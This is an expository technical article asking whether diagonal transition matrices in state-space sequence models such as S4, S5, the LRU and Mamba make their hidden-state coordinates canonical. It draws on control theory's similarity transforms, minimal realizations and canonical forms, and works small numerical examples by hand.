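# Do diagonal state matrices give state-space models a canonical hidden-state basis?

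## What is the hidden state of a state-space model, and what would make its coordinates special?

A state-space model is a neural network layer for sequences such as text, audio or DNA. It processes the sequence one element at a time, and at each step it updates a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, and uses it to compute its output. Transformers, the more widespread design, keep a record of every earlier token and use it at each step. A state-space model has no such record, so whatever it retains about the past must be in the hidden state. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, treat compressing context into a small state as the basic problem of sequence modelling. It is natural to ask whether a person could interpret the numbers in that state one at a time.

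Most state-space models since 2022 update the state with a diagonal matrix, so each number in the state decays at its own rate and does not mix with the others. The question is whether this makes the individual numbers special in a way that the coordinates of a network's internal vectors usually are not.

### The recurrence, with two modes worked by hand

In its simplest form the layer takes in one number x_t per token and puts out one number y_t:

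h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

The hidden state h_t is a vector of N numbers. The transition matrix A multiplies the old state, the write map B adds the new input to the state, and the read map C turns the state into output. When A is diagonal, the state update separates into N equations, h_t[n] = a_n h_{t−1}[n] + b_n x_t. Each coordinate, together with its multiplier a_n, is a mode, and a_n is its eigenvalue.

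In a two-mode example, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, both write weights are 1, and the read weights are 1 and −1, so the output is the first coordinate minus the second. The state starts at zero, and the inputs are 1, then 0, then 2.

| Step | Input | First mode (0.9) | Second mode (0.5) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.81 + 2 = 2.81 | 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 | 0.56 |

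The two coordinates update independently. Each is a running sum of past inputs, with an input from k steps ago weighted by 0.9^k in the first coordinate and 0.5^k in the second. The time constant, the number of tokens after which a contribution has shrunk to about 37% of its original size, is 9.5 tokens for the first coordinate and 1.4 for the second.

The multipliers come from a continuous-time equation. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), which introduced the model S4, starts from the standard control-theory equation h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t) and treats the input sequence as samples of a smooth signal taken every Δ units of time. A discretization rule turns this equation into a step-by-step recurrence. The usual rule in later models holds the input constant between samples, which makes the multiplier exp(ΔA). A mode with continuous rate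 a (a negative number) is therefore multiplied by exp(Δa) at each token and has a time constant of 1/(Δ|a|) tokens. In the example, with Δ = 1, the two rates are about −0.105 and −0.693. Doubling Δ squares both multipliers, to 0.81 and 0.25, so both modes decay twice as fast.

Papers often write A for both the continuous matrix and the discrete one, sometimes with a bar over the discrete one. In Mamba, A is the continuous matrix, and A_t = exp(Δ_t A) is the transition matrix that multiplies the state at token t. The step size Δ_t has a subscript because Mamba recomputes it from each input. Models that compute the step size, the write map or the read map from the input are called selective.

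### Why the matrix became diagonal

State-space models use diagonal state matrices to reduce computation. S4's predecessor used a dense matrix, for which the work of computing the states grows with the square of N. Gu, Goel and Ré noted that changing the coordinates of the state doesn't change what the layer computes, and proposed using that freedom to put A into a "canonical form" in which the arithmetic is faster. A diagonal matrix would have been ideal, but S4 was good at long sequences because of the HiPPO matrix, which comes from a theory of how to summarize a signal as it arrives. This matrix can be diagonalized in theory, but the change of coordinates contains entries as large as 2^(4N/3), which is more than 10^25 for a state of 64 numbers. S4 instead used a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction, which required a fairly intricate algorithm.

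*Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (Gupta, Gu and Berant, 2022) then dropped the correction. Its model, DSS, averaged 81.88 on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements, against 80.21 for S4 in the paper's own runs. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gave a reason for this result. As the state size grows without limit, the truncated matrix produces the same dynamics as the full one. That paper's version, S4D, needs two lines of code for the computation that had made S4 hard to implement.

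The next models were also designed for speed. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, built S5 around the parallel scan, an algorithm that processes all the steps of a recurrence at once by combining them in pairs. Each combination takes on the order of the cube of the state size in operations with a dense matrix, but only on the order of the state size with a diagonal one. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, started from ordinary recurrent networks and reached a similar design, the LRU. On one image task, their diagonal linear version trained about eight times faster than a dense nonlinear one. Mamba kept the diagonal form, also for speed. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a 2026 post by Mamba's developers, notes that theory doesn't restrict the transition matrix, but computational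 constraints keep it structured.

Some of these papers do use words like "interpretable" and "transparency". The S4D paper applies this language to the convolution kernel, the list of weights that determine how much each past input contributes to the output. For a diagonal model, the formula for these weights is easy to interpret because it is a sum of decaying exponentials. Nobody chose the diagonal matrix so that one coordinate would hold the subject of the sentence and another the current line number. If trained models turn out to work that way, it will be a by-product of that choice.

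### Channels and modes in a Mamba layer

The layer in the worked example handled a single number per token. A real layer receives a vector of D numbers per token, its channels. In the original Mamba (Mamba-1, to set it apart from its successors) every channel has its own small hidden state of N modes, and N is usually 16. For channel d and mode n the update is

h_t[d, n] = exp(Δ_t[d] A[d, n]) h_{t−1}[d, n] + Δ_t[d] B_t[n] x_t[d]

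and the output of channel d is the sum over its modes of C_t[n] h_t[d, n]. The factor Δ_t B_t is what the code uses. The Mamba paper gives a longer expression for it, and *Mamba-3 Part 2* admits that the implementation mixed two discretization rules because the mixture worked.

| Quantity | Shape | Count if D = 1,000 and N = 16 | Recomputed at each token? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state h_t | D × N | 16,000 | yes |
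| Decay parameters A | D × N | 16,000 | no |
| Step size Δ_t | D | 1,000 | yes |
| Write map B_t | N | 16 | yes |
| Read map C_t | N | 16 | yes |

So there is a separate decay parameter for each pair of channel and mode, but only one write map and one read map for the whole layer. Mode 3 of channel 7 and mode 3 of channel 8 receive different inputs and may decay at different rates, while the same number B_t[3] scales what goes into both and the same number C_t[3] scales what comes out. In the default setup all channels also start training with the same sixteen values of A, namely −1, −2 and so on to −16. (Mamba-2 goes further and gives many modes a single common decay.)

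The extra modes help much only when the write and read maps, B and C, depend on the input. In an experiment by Gu and Dao on language models of about 370 million parameters with input-dependent B and C, going from 1 mode per channel to 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, from 9.73 to 8.71. When B and C did not depend on the input, the same change lowered it only from 9.88 to 9.81. This suggests that modes in Mamba differ in more than their decay rates.

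Terminology varies across the literature. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) calls each mode a "channel", and *PerfMamba* (2025) uses "state channels" for N. Architectures differ too. S4, DSS, S4D and Mamba-1 give each channel its own hidden state, whereas S5 and the LRU have one hidden state for the whole layer, which all channels write to and read from. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024) classes Mamba with S5 and the LRU as a system with many inputs and outputs. This is defensible in one respect, because Mamba computes B_t, C_t and Δ_t from the full token vector, so every channel can influence the others. But the only input that channel d's state adds up is x_t[d], scaled by those quantities, and this matters more for the question of what a coordinate contains.

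### Privileged and canonical bases

A basis is a choice of axes for describing a vector. In much of a neural network, this choice looks arbitrary. The standard example is a transformer's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds its result to. The forum post *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* argues that rotating the stream and the weights together leaves the model's function unchanged. No axis should then be more likely than a random direction to carry information.

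A basis is privileged when the architecture or the training treats it differently from its rotations. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately privileges a basis, because rotating its input is not equivalent to rotating its output. Training can also privilege one. Earlier work had found that residual-stream coordinates are not arbitrary in practice, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The paper also examines layer normalization and finite-precision arithmetic as possible causes and rules them out. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on a 12-million-parameter model, reports that the effect disappears under plain gradient descent. Whether features line up with the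 axes is a separate question, and the blog post *Residual Streams* calls a basis where they do an "aligned basis".

Diagonal state-space models explicitly single out their coordinates by giving each one its own trainable decay. In the LRU, each coordinate also has its own input gain, which starts at √(1 − |λ|²), where λ is the coordinate's eigenvalue. Orvieto and colleagues compared a dense linear recurrence with a diagonal one that can express the same functions and whose eigenvalues start out with the same distribution. Accuracy on the image task was 72.2% with the dense recurrence and 86.5% with the diagonal one. This suggests that doing gradient descent in the diagonal coordinates made a large difference, but it doesn't show what those coordinates came to represent.

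A canonical basis is a stricter notion. The system itself must determine the coordinates, up to a small, explicit freedom, typically reordering them and rescaling each one. In the two-mode example, listing the 0.5 mode first leaves the output unchanged. So does doubling the first write weight and halving the first read weight. The first coordinate at step 3 is then 5.62 instead of 2.81, but the output is still 0.56. The S4D paper notes that, in general, the kernel depends on the write and read weights only through the products of matching pairs, and DSS trains just those products. The size of a coordinate therefore means little unless one knows its read weight.

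A basis can be privileged without being canonical, and vice versa. A dense transition matrix with distinct eigenvalues also has modes, which can be computed from the matrix, but they need not coincide with the axes in which the weights are stored and trained. In the residual stream, Adam marks out certain axes, but nothing in the function the network computes distinguishes them. A diagonal model stores its weights in the coordinates of its modes, so the same axes could be both privileged and canonical. How canonical they are depends on which changes of state basis leave the model intact.

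### Singled out, separable, meaningful

Calling each coordinate a "memory unit" involves three claims that need separate evidence, and canonical axes would establish only the first. The first is that the basis is singled out, meaning that the model determines these axes uniquely, up to order and scale. The second is that the modes are separable, so a researcher can measure, alter or delete one of them and get an effect that makes sense without reference to the rest. The third is that the modes are meaningful, so what a coordinate holds matches something a person could name, such as an open quotation mark.

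A mode can be uniquely identified without being separable from the others. In the two-mode example, the eigenvalues differ, so each mode is uniquely identified, but deleting the second mode changes the output from 0, 0.4, 0.56 to 1, 0.9, 2.81. The second mode had been cancelling most of the first coordinate's value. *Motif-Mamba* (2026) observes that with a diagonal matrix the state dimensions "tend to evolve independently". This correctly describes the update rule, but it doesn't imply that the contents of the dimensions are independent. Both modes received the same inputs, and the third input added 2 to each. The read map then subtracted the second mode from the first, cancelling what they shared.

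Separability also doesn't give a coordinate meaning. If the read weights are changed to 1 and 0, the output depends only on the first mode, and the second can be removed without changing the output. The first coordinate is still only a decaying sum of one channel's inputs, so a value of 2.81 could have come from the inputs 1, 0, 2 or from a single input of 2.81 at the latest step. The time constant measures how long an input persists, not what it represented, and single channels of trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. Mamba's coordinates are even harder to interpret because B_t also scales each input by an amount that depends on the rest of the token vector.

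Meaning can also lie in a combination of coordinates rather than in any single one. With the original read weights, the example's output responds to an input with strength 0.9^k − 0.5^k after k steps. This strength is zero for the current token, peaks at 0.60 three tokens later and then fades. The difference between the two coordinates can therefore be described as "what came in a few tokens ago", a description that fits neither coordinate alone.

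## Why can one input–output behaviour have many hidden states?

In the two-mode example, the difference between the two coordinates was easier to describe than either coordinate alone. A designer could store the difference and the sum instead of the original coordinates. The layer would then carry different numbers from token to token but still produce the same outputs. In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists worked out how much freedom there is to change coordinates in this way. Their results show which alternatives a diagonal matrix has to rule out before its coordinates can count as special.

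### Changing the coordinates and keeping the outputs

Let T be any invertible N × N matrix, and define a new state g_t = T h_t. Multiplying the update h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t by T and substituting h = T⁻¹g gives

g_t = (TAT⁻¹) g_{t−1} + (TB) x_t

y_t = (CT⁻¹) g_t

A layer with matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ therefore gives the same outputs as a layer with A, B and C for every input, as long as both start from the zero state. Replacing one set of matrices with the other is called a change of state basis, or a similarity transformation.

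Take the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 again, with both write weights equal to 1, and now set both read weights to 1 as well, so that the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Rotate the axes by 45°, using the T with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The new transition matrix has rows (0.7, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.7), and the write map and the read map both become (√2, 0). (Rotating the other way turns −0.2 into +0.2.) The input now enters the first coordinate only, and the output comes from the first coordinate only. The second coordinate exchanges numbers with the first and has no other contact with the outside. Feeding in a single 1 followed by zeros gives the impulse response:

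| Step | Diagonal coordinates | Rotated coordinates | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.99, −0.28 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.25 | 0.75, −0.40 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.729, 0.125 | 0.60, −0.43 | 0.854 |

The diagonal layer's hidden state contains a slow trace and a fast trace of the input. The rotated layer's hidden state contains a scaled copy of the output and a second quantity that starts at zero, peaks three tokens after the input and then fades. Both descriptions are accurate, and the outputs give no reason to prefer either.

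Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, concluded that the state "must always be regarded as an abstract quantity". Inputs and outputs are physical quantities, but the numbers that make up the state depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. He compared the three matrices to the wiring diagram of an analog computer. A change of basis gives a differently wired machine that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. A researcher can read a neural network's stored numbers to find out which wiring it has, but this doesn't show that the wiring is more than one choice among many.

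### When a change of basis is the only freedom

Kalman showed that if two layers have the same input–output behaviour and neither has superfluous state, some T accounts for every difference between them. A layer has no superfluous state when it is both controllable and observable. It is controllable if no choice of coordinates isolates a group of state variables that neither the inputs nor the other state variables affect. It is observable if no choice of coordinates isolates a group that affects neither the outputs nor the other state variables.

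When the matrices are constant, the system is controllable if the vectors B, AB, …, A^(N−1)B span the whole state space, and observable if C, CA, …, CA^(N−1) do. In the example, B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.9, 0.5) are not multiples of each other, so the system is controllable. The same calculation with C shows that it is observable. For a diagonal matrix with distinct eigenvalues, one input and one output, the system is both controllable and observable exactly when all the write and read weights are nonzero.

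A realization of a given behaviour is a set of matrices that produces it, and it is minimal if no other realization of that behaviour has a smaller state. Kalman proved for continuous time that a realization is minimal exactly when it is controllable and observable, and that any two minimal realizations of the same time-invariant behaviour are related by a constant invertible T. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese develop the discrete-time theory in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* and note that the results carry over unchanged between continuous and discrete time.

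For a single input, T has an explicit formula. Let R be the matrix with columns B, AB, …, A^(N−1)B, and let R′ be the corresponding matrix for the second realization. Any T that links the two realizations must send B to B′, AB to A′B′ and so on, so TR = R′. Controllability makes R invertible, so the only possible T is R′R⁻¹. Observability and the equal impulse responses ensure that this T also converts A to A′ and C to C′. In the example, R has columns (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), R′ has columns √2(1, 0) and √2(0.7, −0.2), and R′R⁻¹ is the 45° rotation.

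Kalman pointed out a parallel with a theorem of E. F. Moore on finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states. Every strongly connected machine of this kind has a smallest equivalent, which is unique up to renaming its states. Similarly, the smallest linear system with a given input–output behaviour is unique up to a change of basis. This leaves far more possible versions, because a change of basis can mix coordinates as well as rename them.

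The result fails without minimality. If the read weights are 1 and 0, changing the second mode's eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.2 doesn't affect the output, yet no T connects the two versions because their eigenvalues differ. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed a series of wrong stability analyses on engineers who had lost track of such modes. Training doesn't enforce minimality, so a trained layer may have modes that cannot be detected from its outputs.

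One of Kalman's examples shows that hidden state can go unnoticed even when every coordinate has a physical name. His circuit has two state variables, the magnetic flux in an inductor and the charge on a capacitor. The input voltage drives both, and both contribute to the current. But the component values are matched so that flux and charge decay at the same rate, and they enter the current with opposite signs. If the circuit starts at rest, their contributions cancel at every moment and it behaves like a plain resistor. Changing coordinates from flux and charge to half their sum and half their difference shows why. The input drives only the sum, and the current depends only on the difference.

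### What no change of basis can alter

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then Tv is an eigenvector of TAT⁻¹ with the same λ, so changing the basis doesn't change the eigenvalues. The rotated matrix in the example has no entry equal to 0.9 or 0.5, but its eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.5, because they are the only two numbers whose sum is its trace, 1.4, and whose product is its determinant, 0.45.

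The impulse response is also invariant. Its value k steps after the input is CA^kB, which a change of basis turns into CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)^k TB, where every T cancels with a T⁻¹. The transfer function is the sum of these values, each multiplied by z^(−k), so it is invariant too. For the example it is (2z² − 1.4z)/(z² − 1.4z + 0.45), and the denominator is the characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the eigenvalues. Controllability, observability and the minimal number of state variables don't depend on the basis either.

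In a dense layer with one input and one output, the three matrices contain N² + 2N numbers, and the arbitrary choice of T accounts for N² of them. Describing the behaviour therefore takes only 2N numbers. For a state of size 64, that is 128 numbers, while the dense layer stores 4,224. Changing T preserves the behaviour but alters most of what an interpretability researcher would look at first: which coordinates the input writes to, how large each coordinate gets, how strongly coordinates correlate, and whether they interact at all.

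### Three canonical forms for one system

A canonical form is a rule that picks one representative from each family of equivalent systems, which amounts to a rule for choosing T. Control engineers use several. Applied to the running example, three of them give the following matrices, with the state shown one token after a single input of 1:

| Form | Rows of the transition matrix | Write map | Read map | State |
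| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Companion | (0, 1), (−0.45, 1.4) | (2, 1.4) | (1, 0) | (1.4, 1.06) |
| Balanced | (0.85, −0.14), (−0.14, 0.55) | (1.30, 0.57) | (1.30, 0.57) | (1.02, 0.14) |

The modal form makes the transition matrix diagonal. When some eigenvalues coincide a diagonal form may not exist, and the Jordan form, which allows a few 1s next to the diagonal, takes its place. The rule also needs a convention for scale. Kalman describes one that he credits to Lur'e, in which every write weight equals 1. By training only the products of write and read weights, DSS in effect adopts the same convention, as Gu and colleagues point out. They found that training the write weights as well gave a small but consistent improvement, although this adds no new functions. They also recall the classical result that almost every state-space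 model has an equivalent diagonal form, if complex numbers are allowed. A diagonal architecture therefore gives up very little in what it can express, and its main effect is to select a representative. (Finding a good one numerically can be hard, as the HiPPO matrix showed.)

The companion form takes its entries from the characteristic polynomial z² − 1.4z + 0.45. In the version shown, the first coordinate is the current output, and the second is what the next output will be if the next input is zero. The modal coordinates have no such plain description. But the same construction gives coordinates with these descriptions for any observable two-state system with one output, so we can't infer from them what this particular system has learned.

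The balanced form gives equal weight to writing to the state and reading from it. It uses two matrices called Gramians. One measures how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state, and the other measures how strongly each direction shows up in later outputs. In balanced coordinates, the two Gramians are the same diagonal matrix. For the example, this requires a rotation of about 21°, and the diagonal entries are 5.98 and 0.62, so the first coordinate matters much more than the second. Engineers use this ranking to choose which coordinates to drop when they shrink a model.

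The modal and balanced forms make coordinates independent in different senses. Modal coordinates update independently, but their values are correlated (0.69 in the example, if the inputs are random and unrelated to each other). The two balanced coordinates have uncorrelated values, but each feeds into the other at every step. In this example, no basis gives coordinates that both update independently and have uncorrelated values.

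All three bases are canonical in the sense defined earlier, provided no eigenvalues or Gramian entries coincide, so being canonical is a fairly weak distinction. In a diagonal state-space model, the modal basis is also privileged, because the architecture trains its weights in that basis and cannot represent most of the others. The case for the modal basis has to rest on this as well. A diagonal matrix still leaves some freedom in the choice of basis, which has to be calculated separately.

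### When no rule can be continuous

A canonical form can be unique and still change abruptly when the system changes slightly. Hazewinkel (1977), in *Moduli and Canonical Forms for Linear Dynamical Systems II*, calls a form continuous if small changes in A, B and C produce only small changes in the canonical matrices. This property is useful for estimating the matrices from noisy data or comparing two checkpoints of one model during training. The Jordan form is not continuous. The matrix with rows (0.7, ε) and (0, 0.7) has a Jordan form with rows (0.7, 1) and (0, 0.7) for every nonzero ε. When ε is zero, the matrix is already diagonal, so its Jordan form has a 0 in place of the 1.

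Hazewinkel and Kalman proved in *On Invariants, Canonical Forms and Moduli* (1976) that no continuous algebraic canonical form covers all controllable systems with two or more inputs. With a single input, such a form exists because the vectors B, AB, …, A^(N−1)B can serve as the axes for every controllable system. With several inputs, there are more than N such vectors to choose from, and no single selection works for all systems. Each selection still gives a continuous form for the systems in which its vectors are independent.

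That left open the more relevant case of systems that are both controllable and observable. The following year, Hazewinkel showed that for real matrices, these systems have a continuous canonical form if and only if they have one input or one output. With more than one of each, no such form exists even if we consider only systems whose eigenvalues are all real, distinct and nonzero.

Even a single mode with two inputs and two outputs has no continuous canonical form. Suppose its write weights and read weights are both (cos θ, sin θ). The outputs depend only on the products of a read weight and a write weight. As θ goes from 0° to 180°, these products return to their starting values, but the write weights go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). A canonical form would have to assign the same weights at both ends, and no continuous rule can do so without making the weights zero at some angle. With only one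 input, the write weight is a single nonzero number, so it can always be rescaled to 1.

When the eigenvalues are real and distinct, sorting them by size and scaling each mode's write weights to length 1 are both continuous, so the signs are the only obstacle to a continuous canonical form. The theorem therefore only slightly weakens the idea that modes can be identified and followed through training, but it shows that a positive value in a mode can't have a fixed meaning across all models. A continuous form exists for S4 and S4D, where each channel's system has one input and one output, but not for S5 and the LRU, whose shared state has many of both. These theorems are about constant matrices, so they don't cover Mamba, whose matrices change from token to token.

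### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians use state-space models with random noise added to the state and the observations, and they usually estimate the matrices by maximum likelihood. The same freedom in choosing the hidden state makes these matrices unidentifiable. *State-space modeling of dynamic genetic networks* (2013) fits such a model to gene activity measured in T-cells, with four hidden variables that represent unmeasured regulators such as transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. For any invertible matrix T, replacing the hidden variables θ by Tθ and adjusting the model's matrices to match leaves the likelihood unchanged, so infinitely many sets of estimates fit the data equally well.

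This affects what a biologist can conclude from the transition matrix, which is supposed to describe how the hidden regulators influence one another. If the two-mode example were a model of two regulators, the diagonal coordinates would show two regulators that don't affect each other, and the rotated coordinates would show two that inhibit each other with strength 0.2. The paper's finding that its four regulators have few significant interactions could therefore depend on the choice of coordinates. Its estimates of the direct effect of one gene on another don't have this problem, because they relate measured quantities, which T doesn't change.

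The usual remedy is to add constraints. Lotsi and Wit (2018), in *Network estimation in State Space Model with L1-regularization constraint*, require the noise in the hidden variables to have identity covariance, and state that this affects only the variables' scale. The constraint does fix the scale, but it still allows rotations, including the 45° rotation, because a change of basis T turns the identity covariance into TTᵀ, which is still the identity whenever T is a rotation. The 2013 paper also fixes a diagonal covariance for the initial state, which excludes rotations if the diagonal entries all differ but allows them if the entries are equal.

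Lotsi and Wit also limit the sum of the absolute values in each matrix, because they expect gene networks to be sparse. Unlike the noise constraint, this limit distinguishes a basis from its rotations, but it doesn't necessarily favour the modes. In the two-mode example, the absolute values in A, B and C add up to 5.4 in the diagonal coordinates and about 4.6 after the 45° rotation, so a penalty on that total would favour the rotated coordinates, in which the two variables interact.

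## What freedom is left when every mode has its own decay rate?

The 45° rotation turned two independent modes into two variables that inhibit each other with strength 0.2. A diagonal state-space model has no parameter for that interaction, so training could never have produced the rotated version. The model allows only changes of basis that keep the transition matrix diagonal. If all its modes decay at different rates, these changes can only reorder the coordinates and rescale each one.

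### Why only order and scale remain

Let A be diagonal with entries λ_1, …, λ_N, all different. Suppose a change of basis T leads to another diagonal matrix A′ = TAT⁻¹, with entries λ′_1, …, λ′_N. Multiplying both sides by T on the right gives A′T = TA. A diagonal matrix on the left of T scales its rows, and one on the right scales its columns, so for row i and column j the equation reads

λ′_i T_ij = T_ij λ_j, or (λ′_i − λ_j) T_ij = 0.

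An entry T_ij can therefore be nonzero only where λ′_i equals λ_j. Since the λ_j are all different, λ′_i can equal at most one of them, so row i of T has at most one nonzero entry. T is invertible, so every row and every column has at least one nonzero entry. Since T has N rows and N columns, each row and each column has exactly one. Each new coordinate is thus one old coordinate multiplied by a nonzero number.

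For the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix T with rows (0, 3) and (2, 0) is a permitted change of basis. The new state is three times the second coordinate followed by twice the first, and the new transition matrix has 0.5 and 0.9 on its diagonal. The proof uses the assumption of different rates only once, to limit each row of T to a single nonzero entry. With equal rates, a row could have several nonzero entries, which would mix the modes.

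### What the outputs determine

If T multiplies mode n by s_n, its write weight b_n becomes s_n b_n and its read weight c_n becomes c_n/s_n. In a time-invariant layer with one input and one output, the impulse response k steps after the input is the sum over modes of c_n b_n λ_n^k, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. The outputs determine the eigenvalues λ_n and the products c_n b_n, as long as no product is zero, but not b_n and c_n separately.

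In the previous chapter's example the impulse response began 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854. Any sum of two decaying exponentials satisfies y_{k+2} = p y_{k+1} − q y_k, where p is the sum of the two eigenvalues and q is their product. The four outputs give two equations, 1.06 = 1.4p − 2q and 0.854 = 1.06p − 1.4q, so p = 1.4 and q = 0.45, and the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. The first two outputs then determine each mode's product. The two products add up to 2, and 0.9 times the first plus 0.5 times the second equals 1.4, so both are 1. For N modes the first 2N outputs are enough, which agrees with the earlier count of 2N numbers for the whole behaviour.

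S5 and the LRU have many inputs and outputs, so each mode has a row of write weights and a column of read weights. Each mode still has only one scale factor, which can't change the proportions within the row or the column. The outputs therefore determine the proportions in which a mode mixes the input channels and feeds the output channels.

The free scale is a practical problem for anyone who analyses hidden states as vectors. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the state varies most, so multiplying one mode's write weight by 100 and dividing its read weight by 100 will make that mode dominate the analysis, although the layer computes the same function. The mode will also dominate distances between hidden states. Its sign is arbitrary too, since s_n can be negative.

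The ratio of one coordinate's values at two different tokens doesn't depend on the scale s_n, and neither does c_n h_t[n], the mode's contribution to the output. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) measures Mamba's modes by their contributions to the output, so its measurements don't depend on s_n.

### How training sets the scale in S4D and the LRU

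DSS has no scale freedom because it trains only the product of each mode's write and read weights. It also divides each mode's exponential by a sum over the sequence, so the stored value depends on the sequence length. S4D initializes all write weights to 1 and draws the read weights at random with standard deviation 1. If it then trains both, the scale can drift.

Gu and colleagues got only a small improvement from training both. With S4D's method of computing the kernel, accuracy rose from 84.78% to 85.37% on images and from 89.62% to 90.34% on spoken words. The image gain is not much larger than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was as high as 0.43 points. The extra weights don't let the model compute any new functions, so any real gain must come from a change in how training proceeds.

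The scale can affect training. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w = bc. The derivatives with respect to b and c are cG and bG, so a small gradient step of size η changes w by about −η(b² + c²)G. The factor b² + c² is 2 when b = c = 1 and about 100 when b = 10 and c = 0.1. Both choices give w = 1, so the two layers compute the same function, but the same step size changes w about fifty times as much in the second layer.

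The same derivatives imply that b² and c² change at equal rates, so b² − c² stays constant under plain gradient descent with very small steps. The difference in size between a mode's write weight and its read weight would then come from the random starting values. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, so they don't preserve b² − c² exactly.

The LRU sets each mode's starting scale from the variance its state would otherwise have. If the inputs are random and uncorrelated with variance 1, a mode with write weight 1 ends up with variance 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is 1.33 for an eigenvalue of 0.5, 5.3 for 0.9 and about 500 for 0.999. The LRU's input gain γ, which starts at √(1 − |λ|²), brings all these variances to 1. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) says γ is meant to keep all units at a comparable magnitude, because states with λ close to 1 could otherwise blow up.

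The equality depends on the inputs being unrelated. When λ is real and positive, a constant input of 1 drives a normalized mode towards √((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)). This limit is about 1.7 for λ = 0.5 and 45 for λ = 0.999, so a slow mode can still be far larger than a fast one when the input changes slowly. Orvieto and colleagues say they used the random-input assumption because it worked well in practice.

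Without the normalization, the LRU stayed at chance on Path-X, a task with sequences of about 16,000 elements. Normalization alone lowered the training loss but not the test error. The model solved the task only when the eigenvalues were also initialized with small complex angles.

None of this fixes the scale of a trained LRU. The gain γ is trainable, and even with γ fixed, multiplying a mode's write weights by a constant and dividing its read weights by the same constant would leave the output unchanged. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses one formula for both the LRU and a plain complex linear network, with γ learned in the first and set to 1 in the second. Orvieto and colleagues also tried recomputing γ from λ at every training step and found that this worked about as well as learning it.

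### What weight decay adds

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training. In its simplest form, it adds a multiple of b² + c² to the loss. Among all pairs with the same product w, this sum is smallest when |b| and |c| are equal. For example, a mode with b = 4 and c = 1/4 gives the same outputs as one with b = c = 1, but the sum is 16.06 for the first and 2 for the second. Weight decay therefore fixes the free scale by making a mode's write and read weights the same size, and only their common sign remains arbitrary.

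At this balance, the penalty on a mode is 2|w|, proportional to the absolute value of its product. Penalties on absolute values tend to push unhelpful terms to exactly zero, so weight decay can also remove modes from use.

Weight decay balances the read and write weights only if it applies to both. Orvieto and colleagues exempted the recurrent parameters from weight decay, following the advice of the S4 paper and earlier work. If a training recipe exempts the write weights but not the read weights, decay favours ever smaller read weights and ever larger write weights, so the hidden state grows while the outputs stay the same. AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the loss, pulls towards balance when the two weights take steps of similar size, but it doesn't minimize b² + c² exactly.

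### One change of basis for all of Mamba's channels

In Mamba-1 each channel has its own hidden state and its own decay parameters, so it might seem that each channel d could have its own change of basis T_d. The shared write and read maps prevent this. In channel d the new write map would be T_d B_t. Mamba has only one write map per token, so T_d B_t has to be the same vector for every channel. If the vectors B_t at different tokens point in enough directions to span all N dimensions, this forces all the T_d to be equal. (T here stays the same from token to token.)

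The weights that compute B_t and C_t from the token can absorb any T, so only the decay parameters restrict it. The decay matrix must remain diagonal in every channel, so by the argument above, T_ij can be nonzero only if the new rate of mode i equals the old rate of mode j in every channel. Two modes whose rates differ in even one channel therefore cannot mix in any channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 and the other with both eigenvalues equal to 0.7. On its own, the second channel's two coordinates could be rotated freely. But the channels share B_t and C_t, so the same rotation would have to apply to the first channel. A 45-degree rotation, for example, can put −0.2 in the off-diagonal entries of the first channel's transition matrix, and Mamba stores only the diagonal. The first channel's distinct eigenvalues therefore prevent the second channel's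 coordinates from being rotated.

*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) applies a classical theorem about when one basis makes a whole family of matrices diagonal. Such a basis exists exactly when each matrix can be made diagonal separately and every pair commutes, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Mamba's matrices are already diagonal, so they have such a basis. The argument about channels shows that it is unique. By default, a channel's modes all start at different rates, so two modes could become interchangeable only if training brought their rates together in every channel of a layer, and a layer may have thousands of channels.

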